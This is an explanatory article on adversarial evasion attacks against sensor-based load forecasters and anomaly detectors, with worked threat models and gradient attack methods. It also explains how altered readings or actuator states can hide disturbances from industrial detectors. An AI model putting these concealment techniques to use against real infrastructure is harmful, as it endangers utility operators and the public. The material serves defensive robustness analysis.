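# Adversarial evasion attacks on time-series sensor data

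## How altered sensor readings mislead a model

In an adversarial evasion attack on sensor data, an attacker deliberately changes the readings that a trained model receives, but not the model itself, so that the model gives a wrong output. Grid operators use such models to predict electricity demand from recent temperatures, and researchers have built others that monitor the flow and level readings of a water-treatment plant for signs of trouble. These attacks are part of adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on statistical models and defences against them. Most work in that field concerns images, and some of its ideas need restating before they apply to time series.

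### One temperature sensor

*Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification* (Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues, 2019) defines a time series as an ordered set of real values. A thermometer's hourly readings, kept in order, are one example. A model usually receives only a window of recent readings, such as the last 24 hours, as one input. A forecaster is a regression model, which outputs a number on a continuous scale rather than a category. It uses the window to predict future values, such as the next hour's temperature or the next day's electricity demand.

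An anomaly detector is a rule or model that raises an alarm when readings look abnormal, and many detectors contain a forecaster. Suppose the thermometer hangs in a cold store and the forecaster predicts 38 °F for the next hour. The sensor then reports 39 °F, so the difference, called the residual, is 1 °F. The operator has set the detector to raise an alarm when the residual exceeds a threshold of 5 °F, so there is no alarm. If the refrigeration fails and the next reading is 46 °F against the same prediction, the residual is 8 °F and the alarm sounds. Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Beyond the Image Domain*, built a detector of this kind for a water-treatment testbed, with a neural network as the forecaster. Their detector adds up deviations over time and compares the total with a threshold, so a series of modest residuals can also trigger an alarm.

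Someone who alters these readings may want to cause a wrong forecast, hide a disturbance or trigger a flood of false alarms. Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the forecasting case as an optimisation problem. The attacker chooses whether to raise or lower the predicted load (the demand on the grid), then looks for the temperature changes, within a size limit, that shift it the most in that direction.

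A concealment attack hides a disturbance. In the cold store, reporting 43 °F instead of the true 46 °F reduces the residual to 5 °F, which doesn't trigger an alarm. An attacker can also cause a false alarm by raising the reading. In the quiet hour, when the true reading is 39 °F, adding slightly more than 4 °F is enough. Repeated false alarms give staff a reason to ignore the detector. Raising the threshold makes false alarms harder to cause but disturbances easier to hide, and lowering it does the reverse. At a threshold of 6 °F, a false alarm in the quiet hour requires an alteration of more than 5 °F, but hiding the refrigeration failure requires only 2 °F. These figures assume the prediction stays at 38 °F. If the forecaster's input window also contains altered readings, the prediction changes too, and the required alterations are harder to calculate.

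*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is the current edition of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy of such attacks. It defines an integrity violation as an attack that forces a model to perform badly at its intended task, and an availability breakdown as one that disrupts other people's timely and reliable access to the service. Wrong forecasts and hidden disturbances are clearly integrity violations. False alarms are harder to classify, because each one is a model error, but enough of them make the detector unusable, which is closer to a loss of availability.

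### Evasion, poisoning, faults and noise

The NIST taxonomy also separates attacks by when they happen. In poisoning, the attacker changes some of the data, the labels or the model's parameters during training, which produces a faulty model. Evasion happens after deployment, when the attacker can change only the model's inputs. For example, adding a degree to last year's temperature archive causes the model to learn a wrong relation between temperature and load, while adding a degree to today's window leaves that relation intact but gives the model a wrong input. Retraining on clean data repairs a poisoned model but does nothing about evasion. An evasion attack can also poison the model if operators retrain on recent readings, because the altered window becomes part of the training data.

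Sensor readings can also be wrong without an attack. Thermometers drift, stick at one value or lose their connection, and every reading carries some random error. Vassilev and colleagues exclude failures without an adversary, such as plain inaccuracy, from their subject. An attacker chooses an error for its effect on the model's output, and can choose a new one every hour, while a thermometer drifts regardless of how the model uses its readings. The size of the error doesn't distinguish the two, since a drifting thermometer may be off by more than any attacker would risk.

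### From spam filters to time series

The earliest practical targets of evasion attacks were filters that separate legitimate content from malicious content. Vassilev and colleagues trace these attacks to theoretical work from 1988 and to two papers from 2004 that demonstrated adversarial examples for the linear classifiers in spam filters. Spammers used a simple version of the attack, disguising suspicious words or adding innocent ones. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2013) replaced this guesswork with a systematic search. The method used the gradient to find the direction in which the classifier's score falls fastest, and it evaded detectors of malicious PDF files, including some built on neural networks.

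In the same year, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, independently found the same weakness in image classifiers. They coined the term "adversarial example" for an input altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. In their tests on handwritten digits, chosen changes caused far more errors than random noise. With pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors in two small neural networks, while chosen changes averaging about 0.06 made the same networks misclassify every image. The networks still classified about half the digits correctly under noise with a standard deviation of 1, which made the digits hardly readable. The complete failure under chosen changes is partly due to the method, which kept searching until the classifier failed, so the finding is that such small changes were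 enough.

Szegedy and colleagues suspected that bad inputs lie in rare "pockets" that random sampling almost never hits. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed a simpler explanation, that models fail because they behave too much like weighted sums. They tested it on a logistic regression model, which is built on a weighted sum and tells handwritten 3s from 7s. Shifting each pixel by 0.25 in the worst direction raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

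Attacks on time series came later, and *Adversarial Attacks on Time Series* (2019) described time-series classifiers as a recent target. That year, Ismail Fawaz and colleagues applied two image attacks to 85 public time-series datasets and reduced a neural network's accuracy by 43% and 57% on average. Chen and his co-authors studied attacks on load forecasting, which predicts quantities rather than categories, and believed they were the first to examine its security. Sensor time series still get less attention. NIST's list of the most common data types in the field includes images, text, audio, video, cybersecurity data and tables, but has no separate entry for sensor time series.

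### What differs when the data are numbers

In image research, a change counts as small if people fail to notice it. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still introduces an adversarial example as a natural-looking input that the human eye can't tell from the original. Nobody looks at a column of hourly temperatures in this way. Researchers adopted the usual mathematical measures of size, such as the largest change to any one value, as stand-ins for visual similarity, and Zizzo and colleagues point out that these measures lose much of their significance outside images. An operator may well be watching a chart and would see a large enough change, but in a system as fast as a power grid, the damage can come before anyone reacts.

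The limit that an analyst places on the size of an alteration is called the budget, written ε. Goodfellow and colleagues offer one way to set it, based on the precision of the instrument. A digital image with 8 bits per pixel discards everything finer than 1/255 of its range, so a classifier should not react to differences smaller than that. For a thermometer, the equivalent figure is its rated accuracy. If the manufacturer promises readings within 1 °F, the operator already accepts errors of that size. For sensors, the budget should therefore be stated in physical units.

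Forecasts also differ from classifications as targets. Szegedy and colleagues could search for the smallest change that flips a classifier's label, but a forecast has no such boundary. Almost any alteration moves it by some amount, usually a trivial one, so calling an attack successful means little until someone states how many megawatts or degrees of error matter. Detectors are a mixed case because they make a yes-or-no decision by applying a threshold to a continuous residual.

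Finally, physical relations constrain the readings. Outdoor temperature, for example, does not swing by 30 °F from one hour to the next and then back. In the testbed Zizzo and colleagues studied, one sensor measures the water flowing into a tank and another measures the tank's level, which depends on the inflow and on what the pumps remove. Altering one reading without accounting for the other makes the data inconsistent. Zizzo's group found that an attacker needed to know how the process evolves in order to stay below the detector's threshold. Biggio and colleagues had found a similar restriction in PDF files, where an attacker cannot freely remove content and adding content may change several measured features at once. Such relations help the defender only if some check tests them, and checks vary considerably in what they test.

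### A toy forecaster

A model small enough to work out by hand shows why minor errors can have a large effect. It takes 24 hourly temperatures, T₁ to T₂₄, and predicts the load in megawatts:

predicted load = b + 20 × (T₁ + T₂ + … + T₂₄)

Each 1°F increase in a reading raises the forecast by 20 MW. If the error in reading i is δᵢ, the forecast changes by 20 × (δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ₂₄) MW. The constant b cancels when two forecasts are compared. The example assumes hot weather, when each extra degree increases the use of air conditioning. A real forecaster would respond differently in winter, and its response would not be linear.

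A single reading that is wrong by 1 °F moves the forecast by 20 MW. If all 24 readings are wrong by exactly 1 °F, and each is independently as likely to be too high as too low, most of the errors cancel. Each error has a variance of 1, and the variances of independent errors add, so the sum has a variance of 24 and a standard deviation of √24, or about 4.9. The forecast typically shifts by 20 × √24, or about 98 MW. This is already a harsh version of noise, because every error is the full 1 °F. If the errors were spread evenly between −1 and +1 °F, the typical shift would be about 57 MW.

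An attacker with the same budget, ε = 1 °F, does the most damage by raising all 24 readings together or lowering them all, because every coefficient is positive. This moves the forecast by 20 × 24 = 480 MW, although no individual reading is further from the truth than it was with the coin tosses. Coin tosses would raise all 24 readings only about once in 17 million windows, and would lower them all equally rarely. They would move the forecast by 240 MW or more only about 2% of the time. A developer who tests the model by adding random noise will therefore see errors of around 98 MW and learn very little about the 480 MW error an attacker can cause.

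Goodfellow and colleagues generalize this reasoning. If a weighted sum has n inputs with weights of average size m, and an attacker can change each input by up to ε, the sum can shift by at most ε × m × n, which here is 1 × 20 × 24 = 480. Random errors with a mean of zero shift the sum by zero on average, and the typical size of the shift grows only with the square root of n.

In the toy model, the worst pattern is a constant offset because the weights are all equal and positive. A badly calibrated thermometer could produce that pattern by accident. If 12 of the readings had a weight of −20 instead of +20, the effects of a constant 1 °F offset would cancel completely, but the worst-case error would still be 480 MW, caused by raising some readings and lowering others. That model would pass a test for sensor calibration errors but be just as vulnerable to attack.

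The size of the worst error depends on the sum of the weights, ignoring their signs, so a longer window does not always increase it. With a week of hourly readings at 20 MW each, the worst shift would be 3,360 MW, but a model fitted to a longer window would probably not keep 20 MW on every hour. If it still predicted 480 MW more load for a week that was 1 °F warmer throughout, and divided that response evenly over 168 positive weights, the worst shift would remain 480 MW while the shift from random noise fell to about 37 MW. Adding inputs therefore widens the gap between the effects of noise and attack. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues found short series harder to attack, and the Italian power demand dataset, which had the shortest series at 24 points, was the second hardest of the 85. They attributed this to the smaller total alteration available to the attacker. The datasets differ in much besides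 length, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

The linear account is disputed for classifiers. *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (2018) argues that adversarial examples exist when the classification boundary lies close to the data, whatever the number of inputs, and rejects the idea that many tiny changes in high dimensions cause them. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) cites experiments in which linear classifiers did not always have the problem. The early digit tests are also evidence against the linear account. With a strong penalty on large weights, a linear classifier needed an average distortion of 0.14 before it failed on every image, compared with 0.062 with a weak penalty, but the strong penalty also raised its ordinary error rate on new images from 7.4% to 20%. The dispute doesn't affect the toy forecaster, which has no boundary and whose 480 MW comes from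 simple addition. It does affect detectors, where the distance between everyday residuals and the threshold matters as well as how far an attacker can push those residuals.

Errors of this size also occur in real forecasters, which are not weighted sums. *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks* (2019) reports that, in a test on Swiss electricity demand, altering the temperature inputs by at most 1 °F moved a neural network's forecast by more than 500 MW at some hours.

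## Deciding what an attacker can change

The toy forecaster's 480 MW error assumes that the attacker could change all 24 temperatures by up to 1 °F each and knew that every coefficient was positive. Security analysts write such assumptions down in a threat model, a description of what an attacker can reach, change and know. For a model that uses sensor data, the threat model covers where an attacker can alter the readings, which channels they can alter, by how much and when, and what they know about the model and the checks on its inputs. A channel is the stream of values from one instrument or device.

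### Where someone can alter the readings

An attacker can disturb the sensor, change a message on its way to the monitoring system, edit the database of past readings, or supply false values through an outside data feed. The point of attack determines which systems receive the false value. If an attacker interferes with the thermometer in a cold store, the refrigeration controller and the anomaly detector both receive the wrong temperature, and the controller acts on it. If the attacker changes the message between the controller and the monitoring system, only the monitoring system receives the wrong temperature, and the refrigeration still runs on the true one. The point of attack also determines which protection helps. A cryptographic signature exposes changes made in transit, but it doesn't expose a false reading that originates at the sensor, because that reading carries a valid signature.

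The best-documented recent case of suspected sensor tampering occurred at Paris-Charles de Gaulle airport, where temperature readings jumped by 4 °C and 5 °C on the evenings of 6 and 15 April 2026, according to The Straits Times' *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets*. Polymarket, an online prediction market, used these readings to settle bets on the day's highest temperature, and the contracts for the two days had attracted about $1.4 million. The French weather service, Météo-France, filed a police complaint. Its spokesman cited physical findings on an instrument and an analysis of the data, according to CzechCrunch's *Sázkaři na Polymarketu zřejmě vzali fén a zmanipulovali pařížský teploměr*. *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, 2026) reported that the exact cause was unconfirmed,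 and no one had been arrested when Clubic's *L’arnaque la plus improbable de 2026* (2026) appeared. If the suspicion is correct, someone put false temperatures into an official record without breaking into a computer.

Tu, Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) showed finer control over a sensor in the laboratory. In *Trick or Heat?*, they used electromagnetic interference to push temperature readings up or down without touching the device or its software. One target was an infant incubator, which heated or cooled its cabin in response to the false readings while its temperature alarms stayed silent. The experimenters had the equipment in front of them and assumed that an attacker could watch the effect while adjusting the interference. They also considered only systems without effective noise suppression. The experiments show that a steady, chosen offset is physically possible on some commercial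 devices, but they do not show how often an outsider could achieve one in a working installation.

Stuxnet is a confirmed case of an attacker changing sensor readings in transit. This malicious software interfered with the speed of nuclear centrifuges and sent false readings to hide the disturbance, as Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2020) note in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*. They also ran their own concealment attacks in real time on an industrial testbed, which shows that the computation is fast enough on real equipment.

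The case for the other two places rests on judgement. Erba and his co-authors name the server that archives readings as a possible entry point but leave it out of their model. Chen and colleagues argue that outside weather services are an easier route than a utility's own systems, and tested the consequences in simulation. Falsified readings are a real danger, but nothing in the accounts of Stuxnet or the Paris case suggests that anyone computed a small perturbation against a trained model. The evidence for that kind of attack comes from simulations and testbeds.

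### Which channels the attacker controls

Access to a channel can mean reading it, changing it or both. The strongest attacker Erba and colleagues consider can read and change all n channels. A weaker one can read all n but change only k, and the weakest can read and change only those k. Reading matters because a false value has to agree with the channels the attacker leaves unchanged. An attacker who sees only one pumping station has to guess the readings from the rest of the water network.

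The choice of the k channels matters as well as their number. Erba's group tested the k channels that helped the attacker most, and also the sets of sensors connected to a single controller. The most helpful channels give the worst case for a given k. The sets that share a controller give a more realistic case, because an intruder who takes over a substation gets whatever its sensors measure. A defender can identify these sets from a network diagram, counting all instruments that share a controller, a login or a data provider as one unit.

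The list should include the reported states of actuators, such as pumps and valves, because many detectors use them along with sensor readings. In the water-tank test by Zizzo and colleagues, the attacker falsified only the actuator states and left both sensor readings true. The false states changed the forecaster's predictions to match the true flow and level readings, so the accumulated residuals stayed below the threshold while the tank overflowed.

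### How large the changes can be

A budget needs a measure of size as well as a number. If δ₁, …, δₙ are the changes to n readings, the three usual measures are:

L∞ = the largest of |δ₁|, …, |δₙ|

L2 = √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²)

L0 = the number of readings for which δᵢ is not zero

The table applies them to three ways of altering the toy forecaster's 24-hour window.

| Change to the window | L∞ | L2 | L0 | Shift in the forecast |
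|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 24 readings raised by 1 °F | 1 °F | 4.9 °F | 24 | 480 MW |
| Four readings raised by 3 °F | 3 °F | 6 °F | 4 | 240 MW |
| One reading raised by 9 °F | 9 °F | 9 °F | 1 | 180 MW |

An L∞ budget represents a tolerance on each reading, such as a thermometer's rated accuracy or a rule that rejects any value too far from the expected one. It does not limit how many readings change.

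L2 limits the total deviation and penalises one large change more than several small ones with the same sum. It suits a system whose detector averages the squared residuals of all its sensors, like the one Erba's group attacked. The match is approximate because the detector never receives the true values and compares the readings with its own estimates instead.

An L0 limit models an attacker with limited access. It restricts how many readings the attacker can change but not by how much, so it needs a second limit, such as the range of values the instrument can report. It should also specify whether it counts channels or readings, since one compromised thermometer that reports hourly is a single channel but supplies 24 readings to a one-day window.

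A budget is ambiguous unless its measure is stated, and the choice of measure can change the result several times over. The 480 MW shift assumes an L∞ budget of 1 °F. With an L2 budget of 1 °F, the attacker does best by raising every reading by about 0.2 °F, which moves the forecast by only 98 MW. Chen and his co-authors also allow a limit on the average change, and they base the choice of measure on the check that the operator runs.

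#### Converting a budget back to degrees

Many models receive rescaled numbers instead of degrees. Chen's group, for example, scaled all inputs to lie between 0 and 1. Multiplying a budget on such data by the width of the original range converts it to degrees. If the original range is 0 to 100 °F, a budget of 0.05 means 0.05 × 100 = 5 °F, which is five times the rated error of a thermometer accurate to within 1 °F. If the range is −20 to 110 °F, the same budget means 6.5 °F.

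Other models subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation, so converting the budget to degrees requires multiplying it by that standard deviation. If the software recalculates the standard deviation for every window, the same budget allows different temperature changes in different windows. A budget of 0.05 allows a change of 0.15 °F on a cloudy day when temperatures have a standard deviation of 3 °F, and 0.5 °F on a clear day when the standard deviation is 10 °F.

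Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment*, found a further problem with this kind of scaling. Every scaled window has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, but an attack that edits the scaled numbers directly can change those values and create an input that no real signal could produce. The group studied a neural network at CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, that classifies signals from two radiation monitors. They were more concerned with noise and beam fluctuations than with intruders. When they applied one budget to the scaled data, only 9.5% of 296 test windows withstood the attack. When they set separate budgets for the two signals, based on observed noise, and ran every altered signal through the real scaling step, 79.4% withstood it. The network was the same in both tests,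 so the unrealistic threat model had made it look far weaker than it was.

Converting temperature differences between Celsius and Fahrenheit causes mistakes too. The Daily Beast's *Odd Weather Forecast Investigated After Polymarket Spike* gives the two Paris jumps as 39 °F and 41 °F, which are the Fahrenheit equivalents of readings of 4 °C and 5 °C. Converting a difference means multiplying by 1.8 without adding 32, so the jumps were 7.2 °F and 9 °F.

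#### Switches and physical links

An attacker can only flip a pump's status, which is either 0 or 1, whereas a pixel in a typical image has 256 levels and can be changed slightly. The budget for on/off channels should therefore count flips, while continuous channels in the same system need a limit in physical units. Integer channels, such as the number of pumps running, can change only in whole steps. One attack by Erba's group used a neural network to generate false readings. Its output was continuous, so the group rounded each status to the nearest permitted value and then corrected the channels linked to it, because a speed sensor must read 0 if its pump is off.

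Links between continuous channels are looser but still limit what an attacker can change. The two monitors at CERN respond to the same beam, so Fink and colleagues split each perturbation into a part that affects both signals and a smaller part specific to each signal.

Physical links between measured quantities restrict an attacker who edits data more than one who disturbs the sensor's surroundings. The Straits Times reports that the humidity reading in Paris plunged on 15 April at around the time the temperature jumped. Relative humidity falls when air warms, so heat near the instruments would change both readings. Editing only the temperature would leave the humidity unchanged, so a check that compares the two channels could detect the edit but miss the heat.

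### When the attacker can act

Sensor readings arrive one at a time, so an attacker on a live channel has to choose each false value without knowing the true ones that will follow, whereas an attacker altering an image can see all of it first. Erba's group applied this constraint to its attacks, computing each alteration within milliseconds and never revising earlier ones.

Readings that the model received before the attack also remain in its window. If an attacker starts adding 1 °F to every new reading that the toy forecaster receives, the first window contains one altered value and the forecast shifts by 20 MW. The shift grows to 120 MW after six hours and reaches 480 MW only after a full day. The attacker also can't revise a false value once the model has received it, so that value stays the same in every later window that covers that hour. An attacker who can edit the stored record avoids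 both restrictions if the forecaster reloads its whole window every hour, because the attacker can then change all 24 values at once.

How much a brief change matters depends on what the model or contract computes. The Paris bets depended on the day's maximum, so one short rise at the right time was enough. Antena 3's *Anchetă în Franța*, which relays a New York Times report, gives readings of 16.1 °C at 9 p.m., 22.2 °C at 9:30 and 16.1 °C at 10. The toy forecaster adds up 24 readings, so a single spike has much less influence on it.

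Ending an attack can also expose it. When Zizzo's simulated attacker stopped falsifying the actuator states, the reported states jumped back to their true values and the residuals rose sharply. A threat model should therefore specify how long the attacker needs to stay hidden and whether an alarm after the damage still counts as a detection. It should also specify who controls when the attack starts. In Zizzo's test, the attacker chose when to begin falsifying the data but not when the overflow began.

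### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker knows the whole model, including its fitted parameters. A black-box attacker does not know the model's internals, but studies differ on what else the attacker knows or can do. Chen's black-box attacker knows the type of forecaster. If the attacker also has similar historical data, they can train a surrogate model and attack that instead. Otherwise, they can submit chosen inputs to the real forecaster and observe its outputs, which Chen's group considers possible where companies sell forecasting as a service.

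Querying an anomaly detector is riskier because a failed attempt may raise the alarm, so Erba's black-box attacker makes no queries. This attacker knows only that the detector uses deep learning, and uses intercepted readings to learn what normal operation looks like. Because "black-box" covers both attackers who query the model and those who don't, a threat model should specify separately whether the attacker has the training data, model type, parameters and alarm thresholds. For a physical process, it should also specify how well the attacker can predict the process.

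A defender should begin with the white-box case, because an attacker who knows less cannot cause a larger error than the worst white-box attack with the same channels, budget and timing. A black-box test then shows how much secrecy currently reduces that error. The utility would lose this protection if the model leaked.

### A utility that buys its temperature forecasts

Suppose a utility uses the toy forecaster to predict tomorrow's load from 24 hourly temperatures, which an outside provider sends each afternoon. The utility's threat model might look like this.

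| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Where? | In the provider's feed, before the data reach the utility |
| Which channels? | The 24 temperature forecasts; all other inputs stay true |
| By how much? | Up to 3 °F for each hour (L∞), in any number of hours |
| When? | At any delivery, with all 24 values open to change at once |
| With what knowledge? | The forecaster's coefficients and the utility's input checks |

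The 3 °F is the hardest entry to justify. A weather forecast has no rated accuracy, so the utility has to use the provider's record of past errors. Suppose a year of forecasts shows that errors of up to 3 °F in a single hour are routine, so nobody would question one. The worst shift is then 3 × 480 = 1,440 MW. The study of Swiss electricity demand allowed only 1 °F, so the utility should calculate the damage for several budgets. If its software scales temperatures of 0 to 100 °F to values of 0 to 1, it should enter 3 °F as 0.03.

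A forecast is probably much less likely to be off by 3 °F in the same direction for all 24 hours than for a single hour. If the record shows that the average error over a day almost never exceeds 1.5 °F, the utility might want to add that as a second limit, which would halve the worst shift to 720 MW. But the limit restricts an attacker only if the utility enforces it with a check before using the forecast. Measured temperatures arrive a day too late for this check. Another provider's forecast could work, provided the attacker cannot alter both forecasts.

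The timing favours the attacker more than it would with a live thermometer because all 24 values arrive together. The first altered delivery can cause the full error, and the attacker can wait for a hot day when the utility has little spare generating capacity.

The second row of the table would have to change for a more realistic forecaster. Chen's models also use past load, which the utility would normally take from its own records. If the weather provider also hosted those records, one intruder might be able to alter both temperature and past load, and a budget that covered only temperature would underestimate the possible error.

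## Computing the worst error a forecaster can be made to produce

A threat model limits how an attacker can alter the readings. Finding the most damaging alteration within those limits is an optimisation problem. Write x for the window of true readings, δ for the changes to them and f for the forecaster. With an L∞ budget, the problem is:

maximise J(f(x + δ)), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every reading i

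J is the objective, a number that rises as the attacker gets closer to the goal. It can be the forecast error, or the forecast itself if the attacker wants it as high as possible. For a linear forecaster with a single output, a short formula gives the exact maximum of J. For a neural network, an analyst usually has to search for the worst perturbation, and the search can miss it.

### The exact answer for a linear forecaster

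A linear forecaster predicts b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, where the weights w₁ to wₙ are fixed numbers. Changing the readings by δ moves the forecast by w₁δ₁ + … + wₙδₙ. Each term depends on one reading only, so the attacker can maximise each term separately. The largest value that wᵢδᵢ can take is ε × |wᵢ|, which the attacker reaches by raising the reading by ε if its weight is positive and lowering it by ε if its weight is negative. The terms then add up to:

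largest shift = ε × (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|)

For the toy forecaster, the largest shift is 1 × (24 × 20) = 480 MW. Reversing every sign gives a shift of −480 MW. The formula describes the best attack and proves that no perturbation within the budget can produce a larger shift.

If the readings have different limits, each weight is multiplied by the limit for its own reading. Suppose 12 of the toy forecaster's readings come from a thermometer accurate to 1 °F and the other 12 from one accurate to 2 °F. The largest shift is then 20 × (12 × 1 + 12 × 2) = 720 MW.

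Many forecasters predict a whole day at once, with a separate row of weights for each future hour. An analyst can find the worst shift at 6 p.m. by applying the formula to that hour's row. For the worst shift in the day's total demand, the analyst adds the rows together before summing the absolute values. Finding the largest combined squared shift over all the hours is harder, because a change that raises one hour's forecast may lower another's.

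With an L2 budget, even the combined problem has an exact solution. Anand and Pappas (2026) derived it in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* for a simplified, linear version of a forecaster called SpaceTime. The largest combined shift, measured by L2, is the budget multiplied by the largest singular value of the weight matrix, the greatest factor by which the matrix can stretch any input. For a forecaster with one output, this value is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. For the toy model, it is 20 × √24, or about 98, which matches the 98 MW shift for an L2 budget of 1 °F.

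Anand and Pappas also used the solution to study which forecasters amplify small changes. Their model carries an internal state from one time step to the next. If a disturbance to that state grows at each step, their bound on the error can rise exponentially with the window length or with how many steps ahead the model predicts.

### Following the gradient

In a neural network, the effect of one more degree in one reading depends on all the other readings, so no single set of weights describes the model. But within any one window, each reading has a slope, which is the rate at which the forecast changes as that reading changes slightly, in megawatts per degree. The list of these slopes is the gradient. In the toy forecaster, every slope is 20 in every window. A network trained on real demand might have steep slopes on a hot afternoon and slopes near zero on a mild one. Developers already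 use backpropagation to calculate how a network's error depends on its parameters, and the same procedure gives the slopes for the inputs when the parameters are held fixed.

Close to the current readings, a smooth network behaves almost like a weighted sum whose weights are the slopes. Putting the slope gᵢ in place of the weight wᵢ in the linear solution gives the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced for images:

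δᵢ = ε × sign(gᵢ)

Here sign(gᵢ) is +1, −1 or 0, and gᵢ is the slope of the objective J. FGSM uses the whole budget in a single step, which is exact for a linear forecaster but can fail badly if the slopes change within the budget.

Suppose a forecaster adds 20 MW for every degree an hour's temperature is above or below 65 °F, because people use power to heat and cool their homes. All 24 readings are 64 °F, and an attacker who can change each reading by up to 3 °F wants to lower the forecast. The best attack raises every reading by 1 °F, to 65 °F, which cuts the forecast by 480 MW. FGSM moves the readings in the right direction but by the full 3 °F, to 67 °F. They are now 2 °F from 65 °F instead of 1 °F, so the forecast goes up by 480 MW.

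The basic iterative method (BIM) avoids this by taking smaller steps and recalculating the gradient after each one. Su, Bao and Zhang (2026), in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, set out the rule in a form that suits forecasters:

new δᵢ = clip(δᵢ + α × sign(gᵢ))

The step size α is smaller than ε, and every δᵢ starts at zero. The clip function sets any value above ε to ε and any value below −ε to −ε, so the perturbation stays within the budget. In the example, a first step of 1 °F brings the readings to 65 °F, which is a turning point. Software normally treats the slope at such a point as zero, so BIM stops at the best answer.

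Starting from the true readings can also trap the search. If all the readings are 65 °F and the attacker wants to raise the forecast, every slope is zero, so FGSM and BIM leave the readings unchanged, even though moving each one by 3 °F in either direction would add 1,440 MW. Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses the same rule as BIM but gives each δᵢ a random starting value between −ε and ε. "Projected" means that the changes are brought back within the budget after each step, which for an L∞ budget is the clipping that BIM already does. Different starting points can lead to different answers, so an analyst should run PGD several times and keep the most damaging result.

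PGD also needs enough steps to cross the allowed range. Su and colleagues gave their iterative methods ten steps of ε/10, so a reading could move by at most ε. With a random start, it may need to move by almost 2ε to reach the edge of that range. In the toy forecaster with ε = 1 °F, a reading that starts 0.6 °F too low ends only 0.4 °F too high. Averaged over all starting points, the readings end 0.75 °F too high, and the forecast shifts by 360 MW instead of 480 MW. This probably explains why PGD did less damage than single-step FGSM in the group's white-box tests. On data from electricity transformers, for example, PGD raised the mean squared error (MSE) by an average of 4.6%, while FGSM raised it by 6.1%. Twenty steps of the same size would have been enough to reach the edge from any starting point.

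The error a search finds is a lower bound on the worst error. *Fre-CW* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) replaced PGD's signed steps with a general-purpose optimiser and brought forecasts closer to a chosen target than PGD did on all six datasets. Anand and Pappas compared PGD with a simpler method that uses no gradients and rescales the whole window to stay just below a detector's threshold. On a dataset of US births, PGD barely changed the mean absolute error, from 379.1 on clean data to 379.5, while the simpler method raised it to 922.4. An analyst who had run only PGD would have concluded that the forecaster was safe. Some defences cause the same mistake by making gradients misleadingly flat.

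### Choosing what to maximise

Most of these searches need a reference value to push the forecast away from or towards. Su and colleagues maximise the squared difference between the forecast and the true future values. These values are available in a research dataset, but an attacker who alters today's readings does not know tomorrow's demand. Anand and Pappas's gradient-free method has the same problem, because it uses the true future values to set the size of the change.

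For a forecaster with one output, the worst possible error is the size of the clean error plus the largest shift the attacker can cause. The attacker needs the true value only to know whether the clean forecast is already too high or too low. If the toy forecast is 50 MW too high, pushing it up by 480 MW makes the error 530 MW, while pushing it down by 480 MW makes the error 430 MW in the other direction. Guessing the wrong direction therefore reduces the error by only 100 MW.

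A forecast for 96 future steps has 96 errors, some positive and some negative, and an attacker who knows their signs has a greater advantage. Chen and colleagues use the objective of pushing the forecast itself up or down, which does not require knowing the signs and matches the harm to a power system more closely than squared error does. A forecast that is too high makes the operator spend money running unneeded generators, while one that is too low can leave too few running to meet demand.

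Su and colleagues also tested a method from wind-power research that uses a trained classifier to predict which way to push each forecast. In a test that treated each window of road-traffic data separately, this method raised a neural network's MSE by 105%, compared with 86% for FGSM, even though only FGSM used the true future values. The result covers only one network and one dataset, but it suggests that withholding the true values from an attacker does not by itself make a forecaster safe.

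The model's own clean forecast is another possible reference. Anyone who can run the model can calculate it, and the distance from it measures how far the attack has moved the output. But when the search starts from the unchanged readings, the squared distance and its gradient are both zero. For the toy forecaster, the squared distance is (20 × S)², where S is the sum of all the changes, and its slope for every reading is 800 × S. With no changes, all 24 slopes are 0, so FGSM and BIM never change the readings. PGD avoids this problem by starting with random changes. If those sum to 0.3 °F, every slope is 240 and the search raises all the readings; if they sum to −0.3 °F, it lowers them all. Given enough steps, either direction moves the toy forecast by 480 MW. In a nonlinear model one direction may do more damage, so the analyst should search in both.

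An attacker may also want a specific false forecast, such as a flat evening with no peak in demand. The attacker then minimises the distance between the forecast and the chosen sequence, which reverses the sign of each step. Feng and colleagues tested such attacks, but they built their target by raising each true future value by 10% of its magnitude. Pulling the forecast towards this target partly corrects the model's ordinary errors, because the target is close to the true values. Their results therefore show that an attacker can steer a forecast, but not how much less accurate the forecast becomes. A fairer test would use a target that the attacker could specify in advance.

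### When the attacker cannot see the gradient

Backpropagation requires access to the model's parameters, so a black-box attacker has to estimate the gradient from the model's outputs or use the gradient of another model.

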